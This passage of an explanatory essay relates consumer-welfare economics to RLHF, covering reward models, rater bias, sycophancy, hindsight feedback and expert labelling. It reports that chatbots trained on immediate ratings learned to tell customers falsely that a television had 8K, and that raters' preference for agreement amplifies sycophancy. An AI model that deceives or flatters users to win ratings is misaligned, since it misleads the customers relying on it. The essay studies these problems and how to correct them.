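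They find a similar gap in the case for nudges made by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". For Thaler and Sunstein, a bad decision is one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently, and Thaler and Sunstein say that these customers lack well-formed preferences. If so, a manager who puts the fruit in front is deciding what would be good for customers, not helping them get what they already wanted.

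Infante and colleagues make an exception for cases like energy contracts. When several companies sell the same gas and electricity at different prices, it is reasonable to say that customers want to pay less and that those who choose a more expensive contract have made a mistake. The analyst can rank the contracts by price without knowing anything about the customer's state of mind, but has no comparable way to rank an apple and a chocolate bar.

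### Measuring mistakes without an inner agent

Bernheim, who also doubts that people have a single true ranking of their options, has a way of correcting mistakes without assuming one. The analyst sets aside only the choices that rest on a demonstrable error about the options, such as Norma's choice of the yellow box that she thought held bananas. All the other choices count, even if they conflict. If someone's two valuations of the mug are $3.12 and $7.12, this approach gives a range. She is better off buying the mug for $2 and worse off buying it for $8. At $5 her choices conflict, so the analyst shouldn't claim to know whether buying it makes her better off.

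This reply answers much of the objection, but a method that gives ranges can't always determine how high a government should set a tax. Someone also still has to decide which choices to set aside. If the analyst excludes only choices based on false beliefs, many conflicts will remain. Excluding choices made under temptation would resolve more of them, but the analyst would again have to justify counting the calmer choice.

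Each benchmark assumes an answer to that question. Economists who use a dietitian's knowledge as the standard assume that choices should rest on true beliefs. Those who ask people whether they drink soda "more often than I should" favor the judgment a person gives in a survey over the choice the same person makes in front of the fridge. O'Donoghue and Rabin favor the preferences people have when they plan ahead. These are judgments about what matters in a life, which purchase data can't confirm or refute. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues criticize for endorsing preference purification, accepts it as a way of measuring welfare but has serious reservations about nudges. Someone can likewise accept an estimate of internalities and still think the government should leave people alone.

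### Why false beliefs are easier to correct than weak self-control

Suppose an employee chooses a comprehensive health plan over a cheaper one because she thinks it covers more doctors. Nobody questions her wish for access to good doctors, but the two plans cover the same doctors, which anyone can check by comparing the lists. When she finds out, she has a reason to switch that she herself accepts. An economist can identify her mistake without taking sides between different parts of her personality or assuming she has a complete set of coherent preferences.

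A man may know exactly what soda does to the body, intend to drink less, and still open another can. He has no false belief to correct. He wants the drink now, and at other times he wants to be a person who doesn't drink it. An economist who calls his choice a mistake has to give one wish authority over the other. His regret is some evidence for favoring the wish to drink less, as is any money he has spent trying to stop. But people can also regret having been too strict with themselves, and a man who says he "should" drink less may only be repeating what his doctor told him.

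Correcting beliefs also involves some value judgments. A buyer whose headache eases because he trusts the brand, or a patient who would rather not know her genetic risk, may lose something by learning the truth. Experts can also disagree about the facts, as they do about e-cigarettes. In most purchases, though, people want their beliefs about the product to be true, and they agree on this much more than on how far to indulge themselves.

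The soda study shows how much depends on this, because lack of knowledge and lack of self-control contribute about equally to its estimate. An analyst can multiply the self-control part by a weight between 0 and 1, according to how much authority people's reflective judgment should have over their wishes in the moment. For a household with average scores, the results are:

| Weight on the reflective judgment | Share of purchases due to bias | γ, cents an ounce |
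|---|---|---|
| 0 (only false beliefs count as mistakes) | 17% | 0.46 |
| ½ | 25% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 31% | 0.93 |

The middle row matches the result Allcott and colleagues got when they halved the self-control effect because they were unsure how well the survey had measured it. A policymaker who trusted the survey completely could get the same number by giving equal weight to what people want on reflection and what they want when thirsty. Better surveys would reduce the doubt about the measurement, but the policymaker would still have to choose the weight.

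## Inferring what people want from fallible feedback to AI systems

An economist who doubts that purchases reflect people's interests can survey the buyers, give some of them more information, or track what they return. Developers of AI systems often have less evidence. They train chatbots on many judgments about which of two answers is better, usually without knowing the reasons for those judgments.

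### From pairwise judgments to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on examples of good answers. Human raters then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use these judgments to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for diverging too far from the fine-tuned model.

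To get from judgments to scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (score of A − score of B)))

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably raters choose the answer with the higher score. If answer A's score is one point higher than answer B's, 73% of raters choose A when β is 1, and 99% do when β is 5. When β is 0, raters choose each answer half the time. Training uses the same relationship to estimate scores from raters' choices. If 73% of raters prefer A and the developers have set β to 1, A's score should be one point higher than B's.

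Developers who use this method treat the scores that best fit the judgments as the true preference. In behavioral economics terms, they estimate the raters' decision utility.

### How a shared mistake becomes a taste

The formula allows only for random mistakes. Under it, raters sometimes pick the worse answer, but for any β above zero they pick the better one more than half the time. So if most raters pick the worse answer, the reward model will give it the higher score, and changing β will only stretch or shrink the difference.

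Suppose two answers are equally good, but one agrees with a mistaken opinion the user expressed, and raters respond as if this were worth an extra point. With a β of 1, 73% of them choose the agreeable answer, and its estimated score is one point higher. Hiring a thousand more raters would only make this wrong estimate more precise. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise concludes that if raters favor answers that agree with the user, the learned reward favors agreement, and further training can amplify it.

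The cause might also be temporary, like the weather on the day someone buys a coat. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could change what raters reward. They propose ways to test this but don't yet have evidence that it happens. The effect would average out if it varied randomly across raters, but not if it shifted everyone's ratings in the same direction.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted a bias to see how much of it a model would pick up. Sixty simulated raters tended to favor answers signed with women's names. The researchers trained a small language model on the raters' comparisons using direct preference optimization, which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. Training raised the share of the model's answers signed with women's names from half to 96%.

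Their remedy adds a number for each rater that measures how much the rater favors an attribute such as length. But they prove that the judgments reveal only how biased raters are relative to each other. Suppose that, if length adds nothing to quality, Ann's choices fit a bias of 0.5 points toward long answers and Bob's fit a bias of 1.5. The same choices fit equally well if length is worth one point, Ann is biased against long answers by 0.5, and Bob is biased toward them by 0.5. Comparing raters with each other can't show which explanation is right, just as comparing shoppers with chefs can't reveal a mistake that chefs share.

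Someone therefore has to decide how much the attribute should count. By default, Ferrara and colleagues keep it as common as it was before this stage of training. In the experiment with names, this correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. They also tested it on judgments by 227 real raters, who tended to prefer longer answers. Ordinary training lengthened the models' answers by 68 to 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the correction removed about half of that. Nobody knows whether half is the right amount, since longer answers are sometimes better. The researchers suggest that judgments from people known to be unbiased could provide a benchmark, as pharmacists do in the study of headache remedies.

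### Why behavior alone can't separate wants from errors

The ambiguity isn't limited to attributes like length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by what they want, the reward function, and by how they turn wants into actions, the planner, which includes all their biases. They assume that an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Even then, any reward function at all fits the behavior if the observer pairs it with a suitable planner. For a woman who buys a soda every day, three of the possible explanations are:

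| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To buy soda | She always does what she wants most |
| To avoid soda | She always does what she wants least |
| Nothing in particular | She would buy soda whatever she wanted |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do with this kind of problem, doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. All three explanations in the table are about as simple as possible, because each adds almost nothing to a description of what the woman does. Simplicity also can't distinguish any explanation from its opposite, since one extra instruction reverses both the wants and the planner.

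A believable account, in which she likes sweet drinks, cares about her health and underestimates the harm, is probably more complicated, because it has to specify the size of every bias. The researchers argue that it is more complicated but don't prove it. Their other results about simplicity assume a programming language that can express such reversals briefly.

To get further, an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behavior, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People must share some of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Economists make such an assumption when they say that an employee who chose a health plan because of a false belief about its doctors would want to know the truth.

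Evidence about how someone reached a decision may also help. In the researchers' example, Alice calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want to win his money and think her hand is better, or want to flatter him by losing and think her hand is worse. An observer could infer her motive from whether she worked out the odds using her cards or Bob's confident manner, but only if the observer knew what each step in her thinking represented.

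How much an observer can learn from someone's choices depends on how much they assume. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. It defines the true preference as the reward the person actually gets from each option. If the observer assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices eventually disappears, they can learn which option is best but not how much better it is. If they assume that choices settle into the Bradley–Terry pattern with a known β, they can learn the relative value of every option. For example, a viewer with a β of 1 who ends up choosing thrillers over comedies 73% of the time values thrillers one point more than comedies. Random errors help the observer because they are more common when two options are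 close in value. But the observer has to get β from somewhere other than the choices.

### Watching a user and testing one

A personal assistant that learns from its user's choices faces a further difficulty, because those choices depend on both how good the options are and how accurately the user perceives the results. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated user who repeatedly chooses among several options, each with a fixed probability of success. The user wants successes, so its true preference is for the option with the highest probability of success. The observer sees which option the user picks each time but not whether it succeeds.

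Suppose the user perceives 75% of successes correctly but mistakes 15% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds 60% of the time then seems to succeed 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 51% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes choices with the same probabilities as an unbiased user in a world where the option actually succeeds 51% of the time, provided that all the other options are rescaled in the same way and both users start with the same beliefs. We therefore can't tell the two users apart, however many choices we observe. In simulations, even the best possible rule for classifying users from their choices was right only half the time.

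That bias is fairly harmless because it leaves the options in the same order. Biechy and colleagues also simulated a user who perceives only 30% of successes, but 80% of failures, as successes. An option that works 80% of the time then seems to work 40% of the time, and one that works 20% of the time seems to work 70%. This user comes to favor the worse option, and an assistant that trusted the user's choices would keep recommending it.

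Intervention helps detect a different error, confirmation bias, in which people who already expect an option to succeed tend to perceive its failures as successes. The observer makes the user's favorite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user soon gives it up, while a strongly biased one hardly notices the failures and keeps choosing it. In one simulation, observers could identify the user's type with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if they forced the user to keep choosing the option, and after 27 rounds if they let the user choose freely. Free choice subjected unbiased users to about 10 failures on average instead of 16.

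The test doesn't work for every bias. For example, forcing failures won't expose the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success. It's still unknown whether watching users patiently, without intervening, could detect confirmation bias. The researchers haven't tried the test on people, and they say that developers should never fabricate outcomes for real users. They recommend low-stakes tests, done with the user's consent and using evidence the user can check.

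Information experiments, such as the one with lightbulbs, also intervene, but by giving people true facts. A randomly chosen group doesn't receive the facts, so researchers can measure their average effect without a detailed model of how each person learns. Researchers also observe what people choose once informed, whereas forced failures only indicate that a particular user is biased. With either approach, researchers can misread people who don't change their minds. Someone who has seen an option work a hundred times is right not to abandon it after a few failures, and a car buyer who ignores fuel costs may simply prefer a Mustang despite them.

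A developer could adapt the lightbulb design by showing a random half of raters a verified list of the factual errors in each answer. The difference between the two groups' choices would be an estimate of how much overlooked errors had affected the raters who didn't see the list. As with the lightbulbs, the method would work only if raters understood and believed the list, and didn't start judging answers on accuracy alone.

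### Giving suspicious judgments less weight

Another approach is to keep the biased judgments but count them less. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each judgment its own β:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (θ − bias score)))

The bias score is the estimated probability that a cognitive bias influenced the judgment. The parameter θ is the score at which β falls to one half, and k determines how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a judgment with a bias score of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and one with a score of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

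A language model produces the scores. In the main experiment, the researchers gave a small model two answers and asked which was more biased, then repeated the question with the answers in the opposite order. They converted the model's confidence into a probability. For each type of bias, they used 20 labelled examples to check whether the model tended to pick the less biased answer, and reversed its scores if it did.

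The questions came from tests of reasoning errors. One classic example describes a politically active woman named Linda and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second, though it can't be more likely than the first. For each question, the researchers paired the best available answer with one that showed the bias. They simulated biased raters instead of using human ones, marking the biased answer as better in three out of four cases, and varied this ratio in other tests. The table shows how often the trained models gave the correct answer. Before training, the model did so 42.4% of the time.

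| Biased judgments for each correct one | Same β for every judgment | β adjusted for bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

When every judgment counted equally, a three-to-one majority for the biased answers almost eliminated the correct ones. With adjusted weights, the correct answer to a question wins only if each biased judgment counts less than a third as much as a correct one.

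The improvement comes from the model that assigns the scores, since most of the simulated raters' judgments were wrong. That model identified the more biased answer in 82% of pairs. Adjusting β raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias where the model was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most one point for the four types where its accuracy was close to chance.

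Horter and colleagues treat the answer that the test's designers consider correct or least biased as the true preference. This makes sense for the Linda problem, because the laws of probability determine the correct answer. It would be harder to defend for a question such as how much soda someone should drink, where a model that labelled a preference as biased would be imposing its own standard. The researchers acknowledge this risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret people's judgments only where psychologists have long documented errors.

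### What raters believe about the system

Raters may also disagree because they have different beliefs about the AI system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one self-driving car takes a short road along a cliff and another takes a longer, safer road. Someone who trusts the car to steer perfectly may prefer the short road, while someone who expects it to wobble may prefer the long one, even though both want to arrive quickly and safely.

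The researchers tested whether such beliefs matter by randomly assigning people to see a video of a car driving well, a video of it drifting and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. People who had seen the crash favored caution more than people who had seen the good driving. The difference was small, with a 1.5% probability of arising by chance, and neither group differed clearly from people who had seen no video. The analysis covered 46 people in each group and included only the answers they felt extremely confident about. The researchers had excluded 113 of the original 259 participants after quality checks, which may have made the groups less comparable. They had also dropped another 8 at random to make the groups equal in size.

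The experiment shows that beliefs can influence judgments, but not which judgments were better, because neither video told people how the car would drive after training. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal judgments as those that would produce the best-performing system, given what it can learn. They illustrate this with a simulated agent crossing a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, judgments that allowed for this led to an average score of −7.4, compared with −8.5 for judgments that assumed it never did. But accurate beliefs weren't always best. When 10% of moves were random, judgments that allowed for this led to a score of 1.5, compared with 3.1 for judgments that assumed a perfect agent.

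Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters typical examples of the system's current behavior. Showing only its successes would manipulate them, even if every clip were real.

### Telling an AI agent or showing it

People who want an AI agent to act for them can describe their preferences or let it see their past choices. Ellis and Huang (2026) compared the two in *Should I State or Should I Show?* They asked 267 Americans to make 13 choices between lotteries, write instructions for an AI agent, and then make 13 similar choices. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of their later choices from the earlier ones, and 71% from the written instructions. It got 65% right without any information about the person, so both kinds of information helped only modestly. Two carefully selected earlier choices were as useful as the instructions.

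Participants' difficulty in describing their preferences seems to explain most of the gap. Instructions that Claude wrote from a person's first 13 choices predicted 73% of that person's later choices. Participants also weren't good at recognizing which method suited them. When one method predicted their choices better than the other, only 56% had picked the better one, which is not clearly different from guessing.

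Ellis and Huang treat a person's later choices as the true preference, even when those choices look inconsistent. For example, someone might prefer a certain prize to an 80% chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the larger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller one. Under standard theory, dividing both probabilities by four shouldn't change the preference. Three quarters of participants showed at least one pattern of this kind, and their choices were harder to predict, especially from written instructions. An agent that reproduces the pattern scores well in this experiment, whether the pattern reflects a taste for certainty or a mistake. The experiment therefore tests how well an agent can learn decision utility, and a more accurate agent may not serve people better.

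Ellis and Huang point out that a person's true preference may be unclear when what they say conflicts with what they do, for instance because they give in to temptation. A man who tells his shopping agent that he wants to drink less soda, but whose receipts show a case every week, has given it conflicting evidence of what he wants. Developers may unintentionally influence which evidence the agent follows. In the lottery experiment, when the agent had both sources and they led to different predictions, Claude sided with the written instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

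## Expert raters and hindsight feedback in AI training

Raters usually judge an AI system's answer before anyone has acted on it. Developers could get better-informed judgments by waiting until the consequences are visible, or by asking people who know enough to predict them.

### Why immediate ratings reward false promises

Suppose a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot for advice. The chatbot can see that options A and C have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its resolution isn't listed. An honest chatbot would recommend C, but if the chatbot says that B has 8K, the customer leaves happier, thinking they've saved $428. If the developers ask for a rating at that moment and train the chatbot on it, they reward it for lying.

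Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found that a chatbot trained on immediate ratings gave this false advice. They argue that an immediate rating measures the user's forecast of how things will turn out, and that the conversation influences this forecast. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating either by giving better advice or by raising the user's expectations. In consumer-research terms, training on these ratings rewards the chatbot for increasing the buyer's error.

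### Showing raters the consequences first

Hindsight feedback is a rating given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences of the AI's output. Real consequences can be slow to arrive, and it may be unethical to let people suffer from bad advice just to collect their ratings. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate them, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS):

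1. A simulated customer consults the chatbots of two shops.
2. The customer decides what to buy from each, if anything.
3. A language model that serves as the "world model" predicts what happens next, such as whether the television turns out to have 8K.
4. The customer, who now knows this, says which shop gave better service, and the developers train the chatbot on these comparisons.

In the main experiments, the language model Llama-3.1-70B served as both the customer and the world model. The researchers compared its choices with those of real people in 10 scenarios, with 30 people judging each. Llama preferred the same shop as the majority in all 10, and its decisions about what to buy matched people's 95% of the time.

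The theoretical result concerns how far ahead the rater needs to see. Suppose raters see N steps of consequences and compare them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Their probability of preferring one outcome to another is then the same as if the difference in value between the two were off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (best reward per step − worst reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor, which makes each step count less than the one before. If γ is 0.9 and rewards range from 0 to 1, the maximum error is 9 when N is 0, about 1.1 when N is 20, and less than 0.05 when N is 50. With enough hindsight, the ratings come as close as desired to those of someone who sees the whole future.

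The theorem limits only the error from looking too few steps ahead. It assumes that the consequences shown to raters are accurate and that raters value them correctly. The number of steps also matters more for some products than for others. A television's resolution is obvious on the first evening, but a soda drinker asked for a rating ten minutes after drinking would report only the pleasure.

### Results with simulated and real customers

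Liang and colleagues tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. They scored each shopping decision by its true utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing, −1 if the item lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price the customer paid. In the television example, option C scores 1 and option A scores 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

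The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small language model from 2023, on 10,000 simulated comparisons. With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

The researchers then recruited 200 Americans to shop with the help of a slightly newer model, Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate ratings and half used a version trained with hindsight. Each participant had to look for an item with a certain feature, question the chatbot, and decide whether to buy. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 twice, before and after buyers learned whether their item had the feature. Buyers could then keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

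| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would think the two chatbots were equally good. The experiment shows that hindsight can correct false beliefs about whether a product meets a known requirement. It is less informative about what people want, and doesn't show how to find that out, because the researchers told participants what to look for and nobody paid for a real television.

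Hindsight training also seemed to make the model more accurate in general, even though all the training was about shopping. Its average score on a set of tests for made-up information rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

### When the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that the world model can make mistakes without giving the chatbot an incentive to deceive. This is true if the world model's input excludes the conversation. Its prediction of whether option B has 8K then depends on its data about that option, and nothing the chatbot tells the customer can change it. If the input included the conversation, the chatbot's claim might mislead the world model too, causing it to predict a satisfied customer.

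A chatbot with no reason to deceive can still learn to give bad advice. If a world model gets one outcome in five wrong at random, suitable televisions will seem suitable 80% of the time and unsuitable ones 20% of the time. The signal is weaker but still favors the right choice. If the world model wrongly predicts that expensive televisions last longer, simulated customers will be pleased with them, and the chatbot will learn to recommend them no matter how many simulations it trains on.

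Shared mistakes are most likely when the model being trained also serves as the world model. Liang and colleagues tested this setup with Llama-2-7B. True utility was 0.12, a little below the 0.18 they got with the larger world model but far above −0.71. This is encouraging, but the simulations were easy because the world model mainly had to determine whether a product had a certain feature. A model that misunderstands how a drug works would presumably give bad advice about it and then simulate patients recovering after they follow that advice.

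Even accurate hindsight can leave out what the rater needs to know. In one test, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only option A, at $950, had them, but option B also had them and cost $770. The simulated customers in training had learned only about the item they bought, so a customer who bought option A would have found that the racks adjusted and been satisfied. Liang and colleagues also tested a version in which raters see the facts about every option, but outside a simulation people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

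### Experts who disagree with each other

Some consequences take so long to appear that neither waiting nor simulating is practical. A psychiatrist interviewed for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) gave the example of a chatbot that tells someone they are doing fine, which may feel supportive but delay treatment for years. Psychiatrists have seen how similar cases turn out, so developers could ask them to judge such answers.

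Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. After 90 minutes of practice together, each rated every answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the answers. The rest comes from differences between raters and from chance. An ICC of 1 means all raters give each answer the same score, and researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor.

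The ICC ranged from 0.295 for active listening down to 0.087 for boundaries, which concerned how clearly an answer explained the limits of what an AI can do. Only about 9% of the variation in the boundaries ratings therefore reflected differences between the answers. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises this ICC to 0.22. By the standard formula for averages, reaching 0.75, which researchers consider excellent, would take about 32 psychiatrists.

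One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. When a colleague gave an answer a 4, this psychiatrist gave it a 2 in 96% of cases. Interviews showed that the scores differed because the stricter psychiatrist wanted every answer to remind users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while the colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Both could see equally well what each answer contained, but they disagreed about what was required. Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging such ratings produces a standard that none of the experts holds.

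The low ICC probably overstates the problem for RLHF. This version of the measure counts a difference in strictness as disagreement, even if two raters would put the answers in the same order. RLHF usually asks raters which of two answers is better, so being equally strict with both doesn't affect the comparison. But different standards can change which answer a rater prefers, such as when only one of the two includes the reminder. Disagreement was also greater for answers about suicide, where bad advice is especially dangerous, than for answers about attention deficit disorder. The psychiatrists rated each answer only once, so we can't tell how consistent each of them was, and three psychiatrists trained in the United States may not be typical of the profession.

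### Experts and ordinary raters on the same answers

Developers can see what expertise changes by having experts and ordinary raters judge the same answers. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with replies by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to Reddit posts from people who were upset or wanted advice. The model agreed with the poster's explanation of events more often when told to reply as a close friend than when it replied as a therapist, a difference of 13 percentage points. Yet 94 American adults rated the two kinds of reply about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

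Two people with clinical training and about three ordinary raters per reply also looked for three ways a reply might reinforce the poster's view, such as agreeing with their judgment of another person. By majority vote, the ordinary raters noticed 18 of the 30 instances that both experts had marked, or 60%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 75%. The experts didn't agree well with each other either, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

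Ordinary raters sometimes give a reply more credit than experts do. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers thought that replies strongly conveyed an understanding of the other person's feelings in 50% of conversations, while experts thought so in 20%.

These studies suggest that ordinary raters misperceive what some replies do, but not that they would like those replies less if they perceived them correctly. Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone can be appropriate, for instance when another person has treated them unfairly. They didn't measure whether the replies left anyone better or worse off.

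In fiction, the differences between experts and other readers look more like taste. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programs, to compare short passages in which humans and AI systems imitated well-known authors. The writers preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the AI had seen only a description of the author's style and some samples. When the researchers trained the AI on an author's complete works, the writers preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. A group of 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI passages in both cases. These readers mostly cared about clarity and flow, while the writers paid more attention to narrative voice and imagery.

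Readers who like clear prose aren't making a mistake about the passage they're reading. If developers replaced these readers' labels with those of trained writers, the AI would learn the tastes of people from writing programs. Trained writers also agree with each other more. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports agreement on writing quality of 0.41 among trained writers and 0.08 among 516 other readers, a finding it attributes partly to the other readers' diverse tastes. But the writers' agreement doesn't show that they are right, since similar programs may have taught them to value the same things.

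### Evidence about facts or a voice for users

Whether developers should prefer experts depends on what they want raters to contribute. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension:** raters apply the developers' own standards to more cases than the developers have time for. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early model based on RLHF, it screened raters partly by how often they agreed with its researchers.
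- **Evidence:** raters help developers find something out. This may be a fact, such as the correct dose of a drug, or what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a word offensive.
- **Authority:** a representative group of people decides how the system should behave, and the developers accept the decision even if they disagree with it.

For factual questions, developers should choose knowledgeable raters and treat disagreement as a warning. To learn what a community thinks, they need a representative group, and disagreement is part of what they want to measure. Coyne recommends dividing a judgment into parts and choosing raters for each. With the Reddit replies, for example, developers could ask trained raters whether a reply endorses the poster's accusations, and ask users how much sympathy they want.

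Neither kind of evidence can resolve the psychiatrists' dispute about boundaries. No fact settles how often a chatbot should say that it isn't a professional, and three psychiatrists can't represent the people who use it. On Coyne's account, the developers must either decide themselves or let a representative group decide.

Informed preferences are harder to fit into these roles because they combine users' tastes with accurate beliefs, which a representative group may lack. Experts may not share users' tastes. Consumer research methods suggest several ways to collect labels that address both problems.

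### Labelling designs based on consumer research

| Consumer method | Labelling design | Tried or proposed? | Assumption that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert shoppers | Experts and ordinary raters judge the same answers | Tried | Experts want the same things from an answer as users do |
| Knowledge tests | Test raters, then predict how they would judge with an expert's knowledge | Tests to screen raters: tried. Prediction: proposed | Raters with the same measured tastes would judge alike if equally informed |
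| Information experiments | Collect labels before and after a random group sees evidence | Before-and-after ratings of beliefs: tried. Preference labels: proposed | The evidence corrects beliefs and changes nothing else |
| Returns after unusual weather | Ask again once consequences are known, or use returns as labels | Simulated consequences: tried. Real returns: proposed | The later judgment is the better one |
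| Willingness to pay | Let raters pay for a fact-check before they judge | Proposed | People know when they need information |

Developers who want knowledgeable raters should test them instead of asking how much they know. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared crowdworkers on a task that required working out whether "they" referred to one person or several. Self-declared experts in English got 68.5% right and the others 69.0%, possibly because the recruitment platform hadn't explained clearly what counted as expertise. Some researchers already test raters. Those in the main studies of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had to pass a platform's assessment for AI work.

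Screening leaves out people whose tastes may differ from those of the people who pass. The soda method would keep everyone and adjust for what they don't know. In an invented example, 60% of raters prefer answer A, which is pleasant but inaccurate. Their average test score is 0.6, and an expert would score 0.9. Among raters with the same measured tastes, each additional 0.1 on the test lowers the log-odds of choosing A by 0.2. The adjustment is then:

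log-odds at the expert's score = ln(0.6 / 0.4) − 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) ≈ −0.19

This corresponds to 45% preferring A, so the reward model should score A slightly below the alternative. As with soda, the adjustment would be too large if people who know more also dislike pleasant answers for other reasons. The test would have to cover the subject of the answers, so a developer whose model answers questions on thousands of subjects would need many tests.

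Giving raters evidence avoids that problem, but only if the evidence changes their beliefs. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), people rated the accuracy of false statements before and after reading a language model's response to them. Most of the ways models pushed back didn't reliably convey that the statement was wrong. A developer who showed raters such responses as evidence might see no change in the raters' preferences and wrongly conclude that the raters already knew the facts. The remedy, as with car buyers, is to measure beliefs as well as choices.

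The guidelines for human raters in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) covered the use of web search and language models. These tools may well improve the labels, but without a control group we can't tell how much of the raters' original preference was a mistake.

Training on real returns would replace the simulated consequences in RLHS with actual ones. Liang and colleagues recorded whether people would return an item but didn't train on those decisions. Returns would understate regret, as they do for coats ordered on cold days. They would also miss cases where a chatbot talked a customer out of a good purchase, so developers would have to follow up with people who bought nothing too.

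Developers could learn when raters feel unsure by letting them pay for information. Suppose a rater earns $1 for each correct judgment and can buy a fact-check that settles the question. If she thinks she has a 90% chance of being right, she will pay up to 10 cents for the check, even if her real chance is 50% and the check is worth 50 cents to her. Overconfident raters would therefore buy too few checks. Developers could estimate this overconfidence by giving some raters the check for free and seeing how much their accuracy improves. They could do this only for questions with a verifiable answer, since otherwise they couldn't tell which judgments were correct.
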